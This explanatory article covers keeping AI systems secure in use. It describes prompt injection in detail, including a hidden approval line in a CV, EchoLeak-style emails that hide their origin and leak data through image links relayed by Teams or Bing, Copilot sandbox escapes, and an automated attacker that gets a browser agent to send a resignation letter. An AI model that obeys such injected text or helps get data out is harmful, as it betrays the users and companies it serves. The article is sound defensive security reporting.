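# Keeping AI systems secure while they are in use, and how far that can be verified

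## What it means for an AI system to stay secure, and to be verified

The security of an AI system is its ability to protect confidential information, behave correctly and stay available when someone is deliberately trying to prevent this. The subject grew out of ordinary computer security, and much of it still concerns passwords, servers and software updates. AI adds a trained model, whose behaviour comes from data instead of a programmer's rules. Nobody can read the model line by line to see what it will do. Since about 2023, companies have been connecting large language models, the models behind chatbots, to email, documents, web browsers and program code. Engineers call such a connected model an agent, because it can act as well as answer, and they call each function it can use, such as reading mail or running code, a tool. An attacker who could once make a chatbot print something foolish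 may now be able to make an agent send out a file.

An early demand for AI security came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held the conference to find out what AI researchers could agree on. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew up a first list of principles from published reports, surveyed the attendees, had small groups rework the wording and then polled everyone on each version. They kept 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of the participants. The sixth, in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is that AI systems should stay safe and secure "throughout their operational lifetime", and should do so "verifiably" wherever verification applies and is feasible.

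Because the qualification applies only to verification, the principle, read literally, calls for security in every case and verification in some. It does not specify who decides when verification is feasible. The principle has no legal force, unlike Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which places a related duty on the makers of high-risk systems.

### Safe and secure

The sixth principle is titled "Safety", but its wording covers both safety and security, and a system can have one without the other. Safety concerns harm that can happen without an attacker. *Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017), an article on this principle, gives the example of a crash in which a Tesla mistook a white truck for clear sky. Security concerns harm that somebody is trying to cause. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue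 of attacks, cites cases in which altered images led vision systems to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Both examples involve a system misreading what is in front of it, but in the second a person chose the error and can repeat it where it would do more harm.

Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google Brain, told Conn that security could be a route to safety, because a system that even a malicious attacker cannot push into a bad action is less likely to take that action unprompted. The argument is reasonable, since attackers search for the worst input, while accidents depend on it turning up by chance. But it covers only the bad actions that designers thought to guard against, and safety in ordinary use does not show that a system is secure against attack. A million miles of ordinary driving give decent evidence of how a self-driving car handles white trucks but almost none of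 how it handles doctored signs, because ordinary roads have hardly any.

Security specialists traditionally divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) applies these categories to language models. Confidentiality covers users' data, private documents and the developer's hidden instructions. Moving any of these to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration. Integrity means the correctness of the model's behaviour, the text it retrieves, the values it passes to tools, its logs and its stored memories. Availability fails when an attacker floods the service or runs up a computing bill so large that the operator has to switch the service off.

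### The operational lifetime

John Havens of IEEE, the engineers' association, told Conn that "throughout their operational lifetime" was the more important part of the sentence. A system's operational life runs from first deployment through every update to retirement, but attackers can start before deployment. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the making and use of a language model into 32 stages, with a new stage wherever different people gain access to different things by different means. The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it, and seven broader stages are enough to show how it changes over time.

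Developers first collect training data, much of it from published lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, so that later downloads contain the attacker's text. During training, people rate the model's answers, and a dishonest rater can reward bad behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. This plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The developer then compresses the finished model, signs it cryptographically so that others can check its origin, and uploads it. Someone who steals the signing key can pass off an altered model as genuine. Batzolis and colleagues also point to models that behave well at full precision but differently after compression, in which case testing the uncompressed version doesn't show how the released one behaves.

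Once someone connects a model to data and tools, an outsider who can email the user, or edit a web page the user will visit, can put text in front of the model and perhaps steer it. The trust boundary, which separates content or components a system may rely on from those an attacker may control, now falls within the model's own input. The traditional precaution is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires, so an assistant that summarises mail should not be able to delete it.

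In daily use, the attacker may be a customer who sends requests that set off long computations, or who probes a filter until its rules become clear. Owners often let updates install automatically without review, so an attacker who takes over the update channel can reach every installation. After a model is retired, its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, may still contain private data that someone can extract. Access keys may also keep working, and an attacker may claim the name of a withdrawn model that some programs still request.

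The sequence is partly a loop, since operators collect feedback from users and train later versions on it, so an attacker who uses the system can influence the next round of training data. Official scrutiny does not cover the whole loop. Batzolis and colleagues assigned the provisions of three sets of rules, including the EU AI Act, to the stages where they apply. All 22 provisions that apply from the model's release onwards require evidence, such as documentation and logs, while ten of the 11 that apply to data and training guide decisions instead. They acknowledge that another analyst might sort some provisions differently. This still suggests that an organisation could have complete documentation for a system whose training data no outsider ever examined.

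### Instructions and data in one stream

Connecting a model to outside text exposes a weakness that nobody yet knows how to remove. The most similar flaw is SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written website builds each query by pasting a visitor's entry, such as a surname, into a line of SQL. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database receives a single line, cannot distinguish the visitor's text from the programmer's, and runs the fragment as a command. Parameterised queries remove this flaw by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the surname separately. The surname cannot change the command because the database has already fixed what the command is.

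*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models may never have such a cure. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the software has fetched all sit in that sequence, with no separate channel for instructions. In his example, the developer of a recruiter's tool instructs the model to score each CV against a list of requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Nothing in how the model works marks the developer's sentence as an instruction and the candidate's as material to be judged.

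The candidate's trick is a prompt injection, which means getting a model or application to treat an attacker's text as instructions. It is indirect because the text arrives inside content that the model reads for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, whose sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. They found that text on the page could redirect the assistant even when the user couldn't see it. They argued that when a model retrieves outside text, processing that text is much like running a stranger's program. They also showed how such systems could face the usual threats of computer security, including data theft, instructions that persist in an assistant's memory, and a worm that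 reads a mailbox and emails itself onwards. Their evidence consisted of demonstrations, some on applications they had built for the purpose, so it showed that the attacks were possible but not how frequent they were. EchoLeak, a flaw later found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made the email version of the attack possible in a commercial office product.

Chat software labels each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, but these labels do not separate instructions from data as reliably as a parameterised query does. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which speaker a model attributes a passage to. They found that text written in the style of a role looked the same inside the model as the role it imitated. When they inserted fake passages of the model's own reasoning into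 user prompts and tool results, attacks on leading models succeeded in 60% of attempts, up from near zero. A label is therefore only one of several cues to who is speaking, and an attacker can outweigh it by imitating the style of another role.

Vassilev and colleagues call the fault similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C would dispute little in that diagnosis, but he objects that the comparison leads web developers to expect a fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make such tricks less likely to work and limit the damage. For instance, they can reduce the model's privileges to those of a given party while it processes that party's text.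 If the remaining risk is too great, the task may not suit a language model.

Security therefore depends largely on safeguards, the protections that developers add around a model, such as filters, permission prompts and blocks on outgoing traffic. These can fail too. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, described prompt injection as still unsolved. Fogel told an audience that lists of pre-approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier, because the command the hijacked agent needed was already on the list (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

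Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people used it for both. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application through untrusted text joined to the developer's prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and wants something the model's maker forbids, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. A model that refuses every forbidden request may still forward a user's email to a thief, because forwarding email is permitted. A good score on refusals is therefore no evidence that a model resists injection. Usage of the terms remains unsettled. The security firm Pillar Security notes that two standard catalogues, OWASP's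 Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection, and that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean.

### What "verifiably" can mean

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told Conn that everything depends on what "verifiably" means. If it means mathematically proved, that might be impossible. If it means that someone has taken measures to make a good outcome likely, that may not be enough when the bad outcome is a catastrophe. A statistical guarantee falls between the two, and it helps to distinguish all three because they support different claims.

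Testers try attacks and count how many succeed. If a tester draws 300 attacks at random from a large collection and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate across that collection is below 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also don't choose attacks at random. An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly, and so uses attacks outside the collection that the tester sampled. Vassilev and colleagues add that evaluations may miss what people with more time, resources or luck would find, and that they describe a model at one moment only. Testing therefore supports only a claim about how often attacks of a stated kind and effort succeed against a named version on a given date.

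A statistical guarantee puts a limit on the chance of some bad event for every attacker within its terms, including those using methods nobody has thought of. Differential privacy, which protects individual records in training data, is the best-known example. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness built in, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if

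Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is close to zero, the trained model is almost the same whether or not a given person's record was in the data. An attacker can then learn next to nothing from the model about whether the record was there, whatever method they use. A common variant adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare leaks. The guarantee limits what anyone can learn about one record, but it does not prevent anyone from copying the model itself.

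The ceiling can also be very high. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, so the formula alone allows the two cases to differ by a factor of e^19.61, or about 330 million. Actual leakage may be far smaller, because the analysis often assumes the worst case. They also recommend auditing by attack, which shows the minimum amount that leaks.

Verification in the strict sense means proving that a system meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do, in every case the specification covers. Testing tries only some of those cases. Proof supports the strongest claim available, but that claim holds only under the proof's assumptions and only for what somebody thought to specify. The computer scientist Anca Dragan told Conn that such methods seem hard to scale to complex and learned behaviour, and that important constraints become easier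 to forget as AI advances. For the recruiter's tool, an exact specification can be written for "never send a message outside the company", but not yet for "follow the recruiter's wishes and ignore the candidate's". Cost has also been an obstacle. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that even in fields with a long tradition of formal proof, such as avionics and cryptography, people used it mainly where regulations required it.

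A claim about an AI system, whatever its grade, applies to a particular version of that system, and deployed systems keep changing. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that the field still lacks reliable certificates that a model trained to behave well will keep doing so after it is compressed, trained further or merged with add-on components. Someone who uses a model over the internet also doesn't know which version is answering. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware of which software it is running, can identify the version but can't show whether the software is any good.

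## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an office assistant breached repeatedly

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). An employee can ask Copilot to summarise recent mail or find out where a project stands, and it searches the employee's emails, meetings, chats and files for the answer. Microsoft states in its documentation that Copilot can open only what the employee has permission to open. Between January 2025 and August 2026, security researchers showed Microsoft at least six ways for an outsider to get at that data, and Microsoft repaired all six.

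### An outsider's email beside internal files

A language model's training doesn't cover a company's internal projects, so Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a search component finds relevant emails and documents, and the software adds them to the prompt before the model writes an answer. These can include an email from a stranger. Its text then appears in the same prompt as the employee's question and confidential memos, and the model may mistake it for an instruction.

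Permissions don't prevent this attack, because the employee is entitled to read both the memo and the email. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to Copilot. They only need the employee's email address, and for the employee to eventually ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email.

In early 2025 Copilot had three defences against data theft by prompt injection. A classifier, which Microsoft called XPIA after "cross-prompt injection attempt", examined incoming text for signs of an injection. Other software removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, which mattered because a web address can carry data. A server's owner can see the full address of every page requested from it, so a password written into the address reaches the owner as soon as a browser makes the request. The third defence was a content security policy, a list of the only domains from which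 the browser will load a page's images and other material.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could get past all three. They named the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed it from public accounts but did not reproduce it.

The researchers worded their email as an ordinary business request to its recipient, because the classifier would have flagged one that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. The email passed the classifier. The researchers also asked that the answer not mention the email, so that the employee would not see where an odd result came from. Once retrieval added the email to the prompt, Copilot treated the request as part of its task and picked out sensitive details from the rest of the prompt.

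Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the email got it to write a link to the attacker's server, with the stolen details in the address. The software that removed links looked for the usual link format in Markdown, a simple formatting code, where the address directly follows the link's text. It did not recognise another Markdown format that puts the address on a separate line further down. The link was therefore not removed, but the attack still depended on the employee clicking it.

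Using an image meant the attack did not need a click, because a browser loads an image as soon as it appears on the page. The content security policy stopped this attack. The attacker's domain was not on the policy's list of allowed domains, so the browser would not contact it.

The researchers needed an address that the policy allowed but that still led to their own server. They found one in Microsoft Teams, which has a service that fetches material from other websites to show previews. Anyone can choose what the service fetches by putting another address inside the service's own. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed. The policy didn't apply to Teams itself, which then requested the researchers' address with the secret in it. Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything.

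The content security policy worked as written. The browser contacted only approved domains, and someone could have proved beforehand that it would. The flaw was in the specification, which covered only the servers the browser could contact directly, while customers needed a guarantee that no company data would reach an outsider's server.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft partly fixed it in April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory and Aim published the details of the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here refers to the product, as Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the exploit against a customer.

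### Microsoft's own account of its defences

A month later Microsoft (2025) explained how it protects its products from indirect prompt injection, which it called "an inherent risk" of the way language models work. It distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee by design that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

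Most attempts to keep an injection out are probabilistic. Microsoft trains the classifier on known attacks and keeps updating it. It also uses a method called Spotlighting to help the model recognise outside text. The software puts random markers around the text, inserts a symbol between its words or encodes the whole passage, and tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. These markers are labels, so they have the weakness that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in labels generally. Microsoft also ran a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked such defences with over 370,000 prompts. This gave Microsoft a large stock of attacks by people who could adapt to what they saw, but in its account of the contest it does not give the share that succeeded.

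Microsoft wrote that it aims to design systems in which a successful injection does no harm, rather than depend on blocking every injection. It compared this to the way operating systems have protections that stop a programming error from becoming a break-in. It blocks known ways of getting data out, lets customers label files that Copilot must not use, and requires the user's approval before an email goes out. Microsoft gave the example of an image-based leak that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported. It said it had blocked the route deterministically and, as with every reported flaw, had looked beyond the single case to "the general class of issues, including variants".

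Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability affects what the company repairs. It counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by stealing data or causing an action the user never intended. This is partly sensible, because people give a model a document so that it will influence the answer. But a researcher who wants a repair must then show how data gets out, and the easiest repair is to block that route.

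Two later additions act on the email itself. According to a Microsoft notice to customers, its email filter, Defender for Office 365, now quarantines messages it identifies as prompt injections, and this is on by default for eligible organisations. Customers can also set a rule that stops Copilot from using external email. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) says many will prefer the filter because it acts before a message reaches the mailbox, while the rule also covers messages that have already arrived.

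The rule's more important advantage is that it excludes an email like EchoLeak's whatever it contains, while the filter must recognise the attack. The EchoLeak email passed a classifier because it looked like ordinary business. Reddy and Gujral likewise argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The drawback is that Copilot can no longer use a customer's complaint together with the company's file on that customer, which is the sort of work people buy it for. More elaborate designs, such as CaMeL, try to separate trusted from untrusted data with less loss of function.

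### The findings of 2026

SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's search page for businesses, became public in June 2026. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes how the data-security company Varonis found it. The attacker writes a request in the search-terms part of a genuine Microsoft address and sends the link to the victim. When the victim clicks, Copilot carries out the request with the victim's access. Marking outside text as untrusted does not stop this, because the attacker's words arrive in the place reserved for the user's own question.

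The data left by a route similar to EchoLeak's. Microsoft's software neutralised images in Copilot's answers, but only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it had already requested the image by then. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image search fetches a picture from any address it receives. Bing therefore passed the data to the attacker, as Teams had the year before. In the demonstration, the data was the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code.

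The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale. On CVSS, the industry's ten-point severity scale, SearchLeak scored 6.5 because it required a click, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said there was no evidence of malicious use. In its advisory, Microsoft classified the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in a command. That category fits SQL injection better than SearchLeak, because a request in plain English has no special elements to neutralise.

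ChatMate, an attack that Rubrik Zero Labs presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, exploited Copilot's ability to run code. Lahav (2026) explains in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that Copilot writes and runs short programs when it needs to process a spreadsheet or create a document. It runs them in a sandbox, an enclosed environment cut off from the network. A safety check rejects code that seems to be probing the sandbox, but the researchers got such code past the check by presenting it as a harmless task.

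*Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes the ChatMate attack, which began when an employee uploaded a Word document containing white text on a white background. The hidden text led Copilot to run the attacker's code, which gained higher privileges inside the sandbox and then used a flaw in the surrounding cloud software to reach the underlying server. Unlike the sandbox, this server had internet access. The attacker could now type a request into the employee's Copilot session, read the answer and decide what to ask next, whereas EchoLeak's author had to decide everything before sending the email.

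Callahan reports on the news site Forkast that the underlying flaw was in Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's system for running software in the cloud. Microsoft patched it in June 2026 and paid the researchers $48,000. Fiehler writes that the flaw was fixed before it was disclosed but does not say whether anyone had used it.

CoSnitch, also from August 2026, affected a different product, the consumer assistant Copilot Personal, but it is relevant to how Microsoft handles such reports. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that made Copilot run the attacker's request as soon as the page loaded. Varonis learned of the undocumented setting that allowed this from Copilot's answers when asked why it was impossible. The attack sent data out through Copilot's ability to fetch and summarise web pages, so it needed no image and the browser's list of approved domains was irrelevant. Varonis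 reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis had seen no sign of attackers using it.

On 3 December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They came from the team behind EchoLeak, which had joined the network-security company Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim. All three began as EchoLeak had, with an email that the victim never opened and that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. They differed in how the data got out:

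- In the image attack, the browser loaded a picture from Copilot's answer and Bing passed the data on. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but had needed a click.
- In the file attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing an address with the data in it. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in the tests they contacted the address between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.
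- In the code attack, a program in Copilot's sandbox sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft's documentation had ruled out any network traffic into or out of such sandboxes, as Antipov points out. The flaw scored 8.6 on CVSS, after a first estimate of 7.4.

Cato knew of no attacks on customers through any of these routes. The table lists the whole series in order of repair.

| Finding | Way in | Way out | Repaired | Made public | Known misuse |
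|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email that Copilot retrieves | Image address, passed on by Teams | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | Link that the user clicks | Image address, passed on by Bing | By June 2026 | June 2026 | None |
| ChatMate | Word document that the user uploads | Escape from the sandbox to a server with internet access | June 2026 | August 2026 | Not stated |
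| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Link that the user clicks | Web address that Copilot fetches | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, code | Email that Copilot retrieves | Direct connection from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, files | Email that Copilot retrieves | Address in a saved file, fetched by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | None |
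| ReLeak, images | Email that Copilot retrieves | Image address, passed on by Bing | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | None |

### Closing exits while the cause remains

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, Faisal reports. They think Microsoft keeps blocking individual routes for data to leave without fixing the underlying problem, that Copilot cannot reliably tell an outsider's text from a legitimate instruction. The ReLeak attacks are good evidence for this. About eighteen months after Aim first reported EchoLeak, an unopened email could still redirect Copilot. Copilot had also gained the ability to write files and run code, and the researchers used both to get data out. Microsoft would probably not dispute their account of the cause, since it has itself called the risk inherent.

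But the model's weakness explains only how the attackers got in. The data got out through ordinary software, which engineers can fix. Three of the routes out worked the same way. An image address led to a Microsoft service that the browser trusted and that would fetch whatever was requested. The list of approved services is finite and Microsoft runs the ones that leaked, so its engineers could test each for this behaviour. Taler recommended such a review in June 2026. Microsoft had said a year earlier that it routinely dealt with variants, yet data could still leave through Bing until November.

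The sandbox failures are similar. A sandbox with no network access is a deterministic defence, the kind Microsoft prefers, and should hold even if an attacker controls the model completely. It failed in ChatMate and again in ReLeak, but a sandbox can be repaired without solving prompt injection. The complaint that patching leaves the cause in place is correct, but the breaches were more avoidable than it suggests.

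The number of findings also does not show that Copilot is becoming less secure. More people may be looking, and they have better tools. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents that devised tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Researchers could make the same run of discoveries in a product that was slowly improving. Attack success rates, measured the same way for each release, would help show whether Copilot is becoming more or less secure, but they cannot be calculated from a list of successful attacks because it leaves out the failed ones.

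### Repair as a security process

The same history can be read as security working as it should. Researchers reported each flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it by the day of publication, and nobody has identified a victim. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, a single fix protected every customer at once, whereas customers who install software themselves can remain exposed for years after a flaw becomes public if they neglect updates. The advantage of central fixes matters more as published attacks become easier to copy.

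However, only the delivery of these repairs was fast. EchoLeak took about four months from report to repair, and CoSnitch took eight. Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack by Varonis on Copilot Personal, took five, according to The Next Web's dates. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so Microsoft closed the code route in four to seven weeks and the other two in twelve to sixteen. Throughout the 109 days from 29 July to 15 November, Microsoft knew of at least one unrepaired way to steal a company's data with an email that nobody had opened. Under the Asilomar principle, those days count as a failure even though the repair eventually worked.

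The absence of known victims is weaker evidence against misuse than it may seem, because customers would have had little chance of noticing either EchoLeak or the ReLeak file attack. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the browser would have contacted only a Microsoft domain. In the ReLeak file attack, the data left from Microsoft's own servers after the conversation was over. Microsoft is better placed to search its records, but a statement that there is no evidence of misuse does not show how thoroughly anyone looked. The lack of known victims is still some evidence, since EchoLeak's method has been public since June 2025 and a large theft would probably have come to light in some other way.

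Central repair also leaves customers dependent on Microsoft's word, because they cannot inspect the change or keep the old version to compare. According to Faisal, the public catalogue still had only placeholders for two of the three ReLeak flaws when Cato published its findings. Microsoft's documentation says that an outside firm, Casaba Security, tested nine versions of Copilot across Microsoft's office products and that Microsoft resolved what the firm found. Such a test covers the product as it was at the time. New features reach customers through the same servers as repairs, and a customer who had approved Copilot before it could write files would have had no reason to examine what happens to files after Copilot writes them.

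Reddy and Gujral recommend treating every new feature or source of data as a new attack surface, testing it before and after release, and turning each failure into a permanent test. For Copilot, this would have to include services that belong to other products, such as previews in Teams and image search in Bing. The engineers who maintain those services can change what the services fetch without changing Copilot, and this may affect Copilot's protection against leaks.

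## Browser agents: measuring resistance from one release to the next

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for its user. It opens pages, reads them, clicks and types to do tasks such as booking a table or dealing with email. OpenAI offers one in ChatGPT Atlas, its own browser, and Anthropic offers one as Claude for Chrome, an extension to Google's browser. Both companies attack their own agents to find weaknesses, and Anthropic publishes how often the attacks succeed. Its figures include failed attacks, which a list of flaws like Copilot's leaves out, and they cover most of a year of releases.

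### What a browser adds to the risk

An attacker can reach a chatbot that has no tools only through what its user types or pastes, but can reach a browser agent through the web pages it visits. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) adds email attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts. The agent can also do much of what its user can do in a browser, such as sending email, moving money or deleting files in the cloud.

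Browsers keep websites apart, so that code on one site cannot read what another site shows the same user. An agent weakens this separation because it reads both sites and uses the user's logins on each. An attacker could post a forum comment instructing the agent to open the user's bank page and copy the balance into a reply. The browser would allow every step, since the user could have done the same by hand. If the agent keeps memories between sessions, the instruction may carry over into later ones.

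OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, and to avoid broad requests such as "review my email and take whatever action is needed." It also has the agent ask for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. These measures apply least privilege by hand, and they give up some of the convenience that makes people want an agent.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

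In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built to find injections before outsiders did. The attacker is a language model that drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the Atlas agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and tries again. After several rounds, it chooses a final version.

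OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The method suits long attacks, where success or failure becomes clear only after many steps. The attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show them.

The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, sometimes using strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not tried. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker puts an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its text as an instruction, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

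When the attacker discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and releases the new version. The company had already sent one such version to every Atlas user. Engineers also use records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. They can imitate real-world attacks and put them through the same process.

Microsoft's repairs to Copilot mostly blocked routes by which data could leave, whereas this loop trains the model to resist incoming attacks. A retrained model may resist untried variants of an attack, but nobody can list which ones. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The update did not end the problem. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got several AI browsers,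 including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

Testing against an attacker that learns gives very different results from testing against a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including Spotlighting, the marking method that Microsoft uses. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence. Some attacks calculated which small changes to the input would move the model's output towards what the attacker wanted. Others used reinforcement learning, or searched through many variations and kept the best. Human contestants attacked as well. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

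The original tests accurately measured resistance to the attacks they used, but those attacks predated the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, in some cases including access to the model's internals, so the 90% figure does not predict what will happen to an ordinary user. It does show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail.

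The US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found something similar in January 2025. Its staff tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which some of the data the agent reads contains an injection. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks written for this model raised that to 81%. The institute also repeated attacks, because the same text can fail once and work the next time. Making 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

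### Anthropic's published rates

Anthropic reports its results in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. The table below combines results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, with earlier results from Anthropic, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of generally available models, followed by Opus and then Sonnet. "Computer use" means operating a whole desktop through its windows and buttons. Rates from September are for models that reason before answering. Only rows from the same test can be compared directly.

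| Test | Model | Published | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Browser: 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 0% |
| Browser: 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fable 5 | September 2026 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| | Opus 5 | September 2026 | 2.09% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 0.28% | 0% |
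| | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Computer use: chance of a breach within 200 attempts | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Computer use: scenarios breached within 200 attempts | Fable 5 | September 2026 | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | September 2026 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| | Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
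| Coding: earlier attacker, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Fable 5 | September 2026 | 9.70% | 2.42% |
| | Opus 5 | September 2026 | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| | Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 0.30% | 0.09% |
| | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding: stronger attacker, same scenarios | Fable 5 | September 2026 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| | Opus 5 | September 2026 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| | Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 19.47% | 15.76% |
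| | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The tests behind the first column of rates were too different to show whether browser attacks became less successful between Opus 4.5 (8.0%) and Fable 5.1 (2.64%). The attacker in November 2025 had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques known to work. For the September test, professional testers had developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran those attacks on the newer ones.

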